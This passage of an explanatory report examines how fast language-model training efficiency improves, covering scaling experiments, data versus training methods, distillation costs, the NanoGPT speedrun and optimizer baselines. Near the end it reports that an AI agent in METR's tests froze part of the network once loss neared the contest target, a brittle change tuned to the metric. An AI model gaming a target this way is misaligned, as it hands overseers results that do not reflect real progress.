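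These savings are much larger than those in the final version of Ho and colleagues' paper, which gave 1.6x for a model the size of PaLM. They probably overstate what developers gained, because developers did not follow Kaplan's rule strictly. Under the rule, a model with GPT-3's compute would train on about 0.2 tokens per parameter, but OpenAI used 1.7. The formula gives a saving of 11x for a model that follows the rule, but only about 3x for GPT-3's actual 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

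### Slow progress for small models

When gains depend on scale, a yearly rate also depends on which old model an analyst chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers adopted a modern transformer with mixture of experts and then only made it larger, increasing compute 4.2x a year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay at 2x.

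The rate depends just as much on the amount of compute. From 2017 to 2025, the first version's curves give a gain of 21,400x for a developer who keeps up with the compute frontier, which Forethought compares with 155x for one who stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, or roughly 3.5x and 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155x comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so a developer of small models who already used transformers in 2018 has gained far less since then.

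The first version also reports only 20x progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the 32x that Moore's Law would bring in a decade. This must be a mistake, because the measured gain was already 26x at about a thirtieth of that compute. The comparison with Moore's Law holds near 10¹⁵ FLOP if it leaves out data and tokenizers.

MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, concludes that growth in compute may drive much of what looks like algorithmic progress, with many small inventions contributing little. That would help explain a puzzle Anson Ho raises in the Epoch AI newsletter. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, but their algorithms don't look different enough to account for that.

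### Weak points in the experiment

Ho finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. The team trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and drew conclusions about models trained with 10²² or 10²³ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. The slopes could change over that range.

A small error in an exponent has a large effect over that range of compute. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about 3.5 times smaller, even if the gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP were the same. The transformer's exponent is fairly secure, because a separate study with the same tokenizer found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale, and acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap. In one test, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training,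 lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

The experiments may also underestimate the gains. The models process only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage with long texts. Forethought also argues that mixture of experts belongs with the scale-dependent improvements. It cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, compared with the 2x in the team's total. The revision acknowledges that newer ways of using many experts may gain more at scale, but places them outside the period from 2012 to 2023.

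The experiments also leave out two likely sources of progress. The team relied on other studies to estimate the gain from better data, and didn't measure post-training at all. Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent improvements do.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the paper. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm between 2018 and early 2026, apart from the transformer itself, probably amount to less than 10x, or about 1.3x a year. He allows 3x for mixture of experts, up to 1.5x for the other components in the experiments, and 2x for everything the experiments did not test. He excludes better data, techniques for handling long texts, reasoning training,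 and engineering that makes better use of particular chips.

On this view, the eight-month halving time results mostly from Ho and colleagues' method. If transformers' advantage over LSTMs were ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018 only because the transformers had become larger, the method would count that tenfold increase as progress.

A commenter doubted that the statistical fit works this way, arguing that it includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute, so it should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. Byrnes answered that the procedure is sound but easy to misread. The commenter is right in principle, but compute and date rose together in practice, and the preferred fit gave LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so it couldn't directly represent a steeper slope for transformers.

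Another commenter objected that the experiments covered only six of more than 40 innovations, omitting several features of DeepSeek's models and Muon, an optimizer the commenter credits with about 2x. One of the paper's authors replied that the study, like Ho and colleagues', stops in mid-2023, so later inventions are important but out of scope. The objection still applies to Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026. Byrnes first guessed 3x to 5x, then raised the figure to 10x after comments like these.

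Byrnes also checked the estimate against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy reports that it matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. The 5x from learning algorithms is only 1.26x a year. But Byrnes chose the four factors to fit the total, so they show only that such a low rate is possible.

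In the same essay, Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year counts some gains twice. For example, adding chips might lower a developer's utilization from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Counting that recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, on top of the growth in compute, would exaggerate the total.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined whether the benefit of individual methods depends on scale. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but has little effect on small ones or even harms them.

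They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
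| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The results fit the two categories only loosely. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent methods improved, but it is unclear whether any beat the unmodified model. The reported gains imply that none did, yet the larger models with multi-query and sparse attention reached lower losses than the unmodified one, which by the paper's definition should mean gains of at least 1. The two model sizes are also too close together to show much about a trend over many orders of magnitude.

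Multi-query attention is a poor test. It lets several parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, which saves memory when a trained model generates text. Commenters objected that nobody expected it to lower training loss and that the experiments didn't measure its benefit in use. Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier result that it left training speed almost unchanged but made one stage of text generation 12 times faster. They reply that its training efficiency still improved with model size, so they keep the classification.

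Their figure for the transformer comes from published translation results rather than from these experiments. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and beat an English-to-German system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23x. In English-to-French translation, the larger one roughly matched an ensemble that had used about 50 times as much compute. They estimate a gain of 20x to 50x, compared with the 91x that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017 in the first version of their paper. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that one compares translation systems and the other extends curves from very small models.

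*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the Chicago team, makes a larger claim. It attributes perhaps 99% of all gains to compute-dependent methods and argues that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. The 99% figure depends mainly on the literature estimates, since the experiments showed no benefit from these methods. Critics also object that a method can help most at large scale and still be discoverable at small scale. The transformer is an example, since its developers showed its advantage in translation with a run of only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

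## Experiments that separate better data from better training methods

Model architectures have changed too little since GPT-2 to explain why efficiency has grown several-fold each year, and better data could explain much of the rest. In an experiment published in September 2026, better datasets cut the compute needed to train small language models by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest of those training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and other experiments suggest that carefully selecting data helps large models less.

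### Millidge's case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. Millidge's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba added vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to Qwen3's training data. Millidge also cites spending on labelled data, noting that the sellers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI companies.

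The Qwen3 comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, but expects Llama 2 to be more accurate on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, part of the gain comes from training data that more closely matches the tests.

In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Rivals can collect a leading model's outputs but can't see its training methods, he argues, so data must be driving progress. But methods spread too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers change employers, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release.

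To separate the effects of data and training methods directly, Millidge proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran a larger version of this experiment.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public dataset. They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also measured how performance rose with compute at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

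The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They differ in their optimizers, normalization, encoding of token order and initial parameter values, among other things. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger collection of web pages, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

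Every model used the same tokenizer and processed 2,048 tokens at a time. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the dataset it was trained on. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and calculated compute-efficiency gains from the scores.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor | Interval for the yearly factor |
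|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x |
| Newer methods | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x |
| Product of the two | 44x | 1.9x | not given |
| Both changed together | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. A formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. The remaining 12% includes random noise, since they trained each combination only once.

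The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If the gains were independent in terms of compute, changing both should give about 44x, but the measured gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x. A formula can fit the scores of 49 combinations well and still be wrong about the gain from the oldest pair to the newest. The measured rate is the safer overall figure because it doesn't assume that the gains multiply.

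Both figures are well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly 3x. Patel and Han attribute the gap to the small scale of their runs, the short texts and the choice of tests. Starting from GPT-2 also widens the gap, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the experiment therefore leaves out the largest architectural gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. The rate for methods agrees well with Byrnes's estimate of about 1.3x a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which also excludes the transformer.

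The intervals cover only one standard deviation. Patel and Han think they understate the uncertainty about methods, because results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and only some of those settings could be tuned. One recipe, NeoX, did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it did better at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on another dataset.

### Loss, benchmarks and the choice of test

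Gundlach and colleagues could compare architectures by loss because they trained all their models on the same text. Loss is harder to interpret when the datasets differ. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that a model trained on simple text has a low loss on that text even if it has learned little. Testing every model on one fixed text removes that problem but favours whichever dataset most resembles the text. For example, testing on WikiText favours models trained on Wikipedia.

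Some researchers still use loss, with precautions. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, averaged it over three texts and found the same trends on each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using loss to judge changes to both data and methods, but rejecting any change that lowers benchmark scores.

Models also score higher on benchmarks when their training data resembles the benchmark questions, and the 2025 study on matching data to tasks measured by how much. In it, researchers at Apple ranked web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of ten benchmarks and trained models on the top 10%. To compare this with other ways of selecting data, they trained more than 500 models, most of them with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP.

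The matched data reduced the compute needed for a given average score by a factor of 1.8 on one collection of web text and 2.5 on another, compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. Compared with no further filtering, the reduction was 4.7x on both. The reduction varied by test, from 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8x on WinoGrande.

The advantage disappeared on 39 benchmarks not used in the selection, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the matched data scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. The measured gain from better data therefore depends on the benchmarks, and a yearly rate of improvement based on popular benchmarks partly reflects how well developers have matched their data to those benchmarks.

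Patel and Han's results show the same dependence. In their experiment, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and patents, which probably help little with the everyday English questions in OLMES. It might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of coding.

Small models also limit which tests are informative. In the Apple experiments, models trained on most of the datasets beat random guessing on MMLU only at 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Patel and Han had to rely on easier questions because that is nearly 600 times the compute of their largest runs.

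### Filtering helps small models most

A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one may be able to absorb it and still learn from the rest. Patel and Han therefore suspect that their 12x figure overstates how much filtering helps large models.

The Apple study supports this. The best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, roughly following this formula:

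percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

C is training compute in FLOP. Extended beyond the data, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the largest training runs now use. That figure is unreliable because the text had already gone through basic cleaning, and because the best share rose much more slowly when the team trained models of a fixed size on increasing amounts of text.

Mohri and colleagues tested a more extreme option, using no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models on each version for many passes to find the lowest loss it could produce, regardless of how much compute that took.

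With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on a realistic dataset, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolating to the full 240 trillion. They predict that unfiltered text would start to beat RefinedWeb, a common filtered version, at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current pretraining runs, so some filtering should still save compute at today's scales.

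Strict filters also leave too little text for a large run. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality tier got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had seen the same documents too often. The Beam developers allow for this by shrinking the datasets in their small tests, so text is as scarce as it will be in the final run.

Patel and Han's experiment doesn't measure the benefit of newer datasets being larger, which could make their estimate for data too low. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has that many. A modern run, by contrast, would have to repeat OpenWebText thousands of times.

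### Methods that make larger runs possible

The experiment probably undervalues methods too. Patel and Han argue that much research on methods was mainly meant to make larger amounts of compute usable, rather than to save compute at a given size. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many inventions fix such problems. Millidge makes a related point in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), rejecting the view that the field mostly looks for small tweaks that lower the loss.

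Byrnes gives the example of long texts. Beyond a certain length, the original transformer needed so much memory that its chips would have spent almost all their time idle. A 2019 change to the attention mechanism removed that obstacle but made the model slightly worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. None of this would count as a gain in an experiment where every model reads 2,048 tokens at a time.

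For small models answering easy questions, better data contributed a factor about three times as large as better training methods. Both factors could change at larger scales, where nobody has published a comparable experiment.

Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are also selections from the same web archive. The gains from better selection are limited when the stock of text is fixed, and Patel and Han did not test adding synthetic text or material written by experts.

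### Who pays for the teacher

Distilled models can look extremely efficient because the usual count of training compute leaves out the model that taught them.

An early example is *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, in which Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with 66 million parameters to imitate BERT, a teacher with 110 million. The student scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI puts the student's training compute at 3% of BERT's, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency for a small loss in quality.

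But DistilBERT required a trained BERT, and training both models took 103% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to run BERT during DistilBERT's training. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's trained layers. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random values instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost. With the standard approximations for counting operations, it is:

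total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The first term is the compute used to train the student, and it is usually the only one counted. The second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose that a teacher with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens teaches a student with 1 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens:

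| Part of the cost | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1x |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 10²¹ | 3.3x |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²² | 20x |
| Total | 1.46 × 10²² | 24x |

If the student matches an older model that used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the gain is 10x by the usual count. By the full count, the student used 2.4 times as much compute as the older model. If 100 students share the teacher, each one's share of the teacher's training compute is small, and the gain is 2.2x. The right figure depends on whether the teacher would have existed anyway.

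Busbridge and colleagues tested this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rose with the size of the student. When they had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave a better result for the same total compute. A company catching up with a rival can use the rival's model as an existing teacher, so its saving is real but depends on the compute the rival has already used.

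Current models seem to need several times less compute when trained on a stronger model's outputs, though the evidence is patchy. Epoch AI examined Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of R1's mathematics score but only 47% of its science score. A narrow benchmark can therefore exaggerate how much of the stronger model's ability a small model has acquired.

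Synthetic text raises the same problem. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends a limited dataset with up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its compute figures exclude the paraphrasing because it happens outside the training loop. Writing one token with that model takes about 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP, and training the study's largest model on the token takes about 3.6 × 10⁹. For a single model that sees each paraphrase once, paraphrasing would therefore take nearly as much compute as training. For the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, it would take about 40 times as much. The paraphrasing compute per model falls when many models reuse the same paraphrases, as they can in this study.

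## Speed contests and optimizer tests on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The rules fix the dataset, the chips and the target loss, so only better methods and code can improve a result. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77 seconds in June 2026, but much of this 35-fold speedup came from techniques that already existed when the contest began.

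### The rules and the records

Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Entrants may change the architecture, optimizer and code, but not the stream of training tokens. Results vary from run to run, so a new record needs enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

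Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, lists the records up to early 2025. The starting time comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2.

| Date | Time (minutes) | Main change | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Starting recipe | 1x |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.4x |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer | 1.8x |
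| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several newer architectural components | 3.0x |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Longer texts with a more efficient form of attention | 8.9x |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and the optimizer | 15x |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Dozens of small changes | 31x |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes found by an automated system | 35x |

In late May 2025, a year after the start, the record was still just under three minutes. The gain in the first year was about 15x, nearly all of it in the first eight months, and the gain over the following year was about 2.3x.

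Some official times are calculated rather than measured directly. METR (2026), a July note on the contest, reports that entrants rerun the previous record's code on their own machines and the maintainer subtracts the improvement from the official time. In one case, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds, from 86.10 to 85.58.

### Catching up with existing research

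METR's April note, *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, helps explain the slowdown. METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by where the main idea came from and how obvious it was. "Imported" ideas came directly from a paper or software library, "adapted" ones needed significant modification, and "invented" ones originated in the contest.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
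|---|---|---|
| Imported | The FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7x |
| Adapted | A pattern of skip connections from image models | 3.0x |
| Invented | Muon | 1.6x |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total gain of 31x. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the gain and invented ones for 14%. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. METR also rated the changes by depth. Those it rated shallow or moderate gave about 21x, and the deeper ones gave only 1.5x.

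Inventing new ideas also costs more than importing existing ones. In July, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour before the 19th record, set in January 2025, and about $2,500 since then. The later figure is equivalent to roughly 16 hours of work and has stayed fairly steady, but it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the rest. The contest's estimates also leave out the research that produced the imported ideas.

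The yearly rate depends on the start date used. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5x a year. But the starting recipe was close to that of GPT-2, from 2019, so the entrants were also using five years of other people's research. Spread over seven years, the same gain is about 1.6x a year, the figure Hans Gundlach reaches in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

The slower rate is the better guide to long-run progress in small models. It excludes gains from better data, which Gundlach thinks could raise the rate to about 2.2x a year, though little is known about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. It also excludes the switch to the transformer, as does Patel and Han's experiment.

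### Records by people and by AI agents

Of the 77 records, 73 are credited only to people and four to an AI agent together with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few to judge from and those four resemble recent human contributions. The record history also does not show how much the human partners contributed, how many attempts failed or how much computation the agents used.

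METR later tested agents directly, spending up to $10,000 on each of six runs that started from the 78th record. The best two runs, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR concluded that autonomous agents had minimal effect on the contest up to that point.

A stronger result had already appeared in June. A post listed by Backlist (2026) credits the developer Recursive with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% improvement, twice that of METR's best agent. Prime Intellect, an AI company that also ran agents on the speedrun, found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

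### Fewer operations or faster execution

Contest records can mix savings in operations with faster or cheaper execution. In the older DAWNBench contest, the cost of training an image classifier fell 184-fold, while the operations needed fell only about tenfold:

184 ÷ 10 ≈ 18

The remaining factor of 18 comes from hardware, prices and utilization. The division is rough, because the two figures may not cover the same period. But treating the whole fall in cost as algorithmic progress would overstate that progress many times over.

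The speedrun uses fixed hardware, so changes in chips and prices can't explain its gains. Apart from needing fewer operations, runs could get faster only through changes in kernels, precision and utilization, which seem to have contributed little. By early 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion at the start. Tokens had fallen 13.7-fold and time 15-fold. If each token took about the same number of operations, faster execution contributed only 15 ÷ 13.7, or 1.1x. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations in each record and also found that faster execution contributed 1.1x over the whole period up to 2026.

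An upgrade to the PyTorch software library cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and storing intermediate results in 16 bits later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Together these two changes gave a 1.15x speedup, more than the net estimate of 1.1x, so either other changes made the chips less productive or the estimate is slightly low. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later changes that saved about 28 seconds in total. It attributes 9 of those seconds to engineering, such as faster kernels, and the rest to machine-learning changes.

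Execution probably improved more before the contest began, because Karpathy's code was already highly optimized. Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, up to $50,000, with the $672 Karpathy spent in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy used about a third as many operations. Faster execution would account for the remaining factor of a little over 2, but the inputs are so uncertain that the true factor could be negligible or much larger.

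Confusing training time with the number of operations can change the estimated yearly rate considerably. In April, METR cited Parker Whitfill's estimate that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware had become 707 times faster since 2019, or about 2.55x a year. That speedup includes gains from FlashAttention and lower precision. When only operations are counted, Whitfill's rate is 1.6x to 1.7x a year, close to Gundlach's. METR's July note nevertheless gives the fall in compute as around 700x.

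### Weak baselines in optimizer research

A new method looks better when the method it is compared with is poorly tuned. In the speedrun, other entrants soon fix poor tuning. The second record came nine days after the first and was 1.4 times faster, using a better learning rate and a different position encoding. Researchers who propose a new optimizer have less reason to tune the old one they compare it with.

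Papers on newer optimizers often claim to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, long the standard optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this advantage comes from weak baselines. Many of the papers used a training recipe from GPT-3, and changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

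They tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, because even similar optimizers can need different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the Lion optimizer. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time until the loss stopped improving. They compared only finished runs, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training.

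To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size:

loss = a × D^(−b) + c

D is the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the other optimizer used.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Against tuned AdamW, up to 520 million parameters | Against tuned AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters |
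|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| Soap | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| Sophia | 2x | no significant gain | not tested |

Muon and Soap adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW adjusts every parameter separately. Wen and colleagues report that such matrix-based methods also beat AdamW in the AlgoPerf competition, which tests optimizers in several settings.

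The gain at 1.2 billion parameters has little practical value. The 1.1x saving is measured in tokens, and a step with a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10% longer, which could cancel most of it. Benchmark scores didn't improve either, averaging 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

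### Do optimizer gains shrink with model size?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute this trend. They suspect that earlier studies chose poor settings for the larger models, which take too much compute to tune thoroughly. They derived rules for how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared.

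Small errors in tuning matter because loss changes so slowly with compute. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, a small change in loss corresponds to a proportional change in compute 20 times as large:

change in compute ≈ 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40%

A setting that raises the loss by 2% can therefore hide the whole advantage of a 1.4x optimizer. Wen and colleagues fit rules for choosing settings at larger model sizes, but they describe a full check at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so poor settings for Muon could explain part of the decline they found. The two studies do not settle whether the gain shrinks with scale, but neither supports a general speedup of 2x.

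AdamW dates from 2019 and Muon from 2024, so even a lasting gain of 1.4x averages only about 1.07x a year.

### Small models and a single target

By early 2025, a record run used only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a billionth of Mohri and colleagues' figure for the largest pretraining runs. The contest's results therefore show little about gains that grow with scale, and they fully count gains from tricks that work only in small models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, acknowledges that some of the methods are unlikely to scale.

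Other improvements from the contest do carry over to different models. In October 2024, Jordan applied the contest recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Training cost $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, the recipe had made the contest's small model about 3.5 times as fast to train, though by a different measure. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many recent improvements to the small language model nanochat came from the speedrun. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, used a version of the optimizer Muon, which shows that Muon works at large scale but not how much compute it saves.

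Entrants also tune their code to one target. In METR's tests, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target, which saved time but would be useless in a run with a different goal. The contest's maintainer rejected the change as brittle, and judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's were worth keeping. Human entrants have a milder form of the same incentive. For two years they have chosen changes by their effect on the same held-out text, so some of the 35-fold gain may not carry over to other text or to a lower target loss.

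## Gains from training after pretraining

The speedrun and the optimizer tests measure only pretraining, but post-training has also brought large gains. On some mathematics and science tests, the first reasoning models scored as well as ordinary models would have with about ten times the training compute. But that figure describes a single advance, and Anthropic's 3x, the best-known yearly rate for post-training, has no published derivation.

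### What loss and compute figures leave out

Loss on ordinary text doesn't capture most of the gain from post-training, because a model can get much better at following instructions or solving problems without getting better at predicting a Wikipedia article. Ho and colleagues' estimate uses perplexity, so it covers only pretraining. The estimates from benchmarks and task lengths include part of the post-training gain.

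Developers also seldom publish how much compute post-training used. One exception is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.) Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter that too little data of this kind is public to work out a trend.

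Byrnes doubts that the gain can be measured even in principle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That is right for tasks that no model of any size can do without the extra training. But if a larger model reaches the same score without that training, an analyst can measure the gain by comparing the two models' compute.

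### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied "post-training enhancements", which include further training but also prompts and supporting programs that leave the model itself unchanged. They measured the compute-efficiency gain from an enhancement instead of from a newer recipe. This gain is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score, divided by the compute used to train the model before the enhancement.

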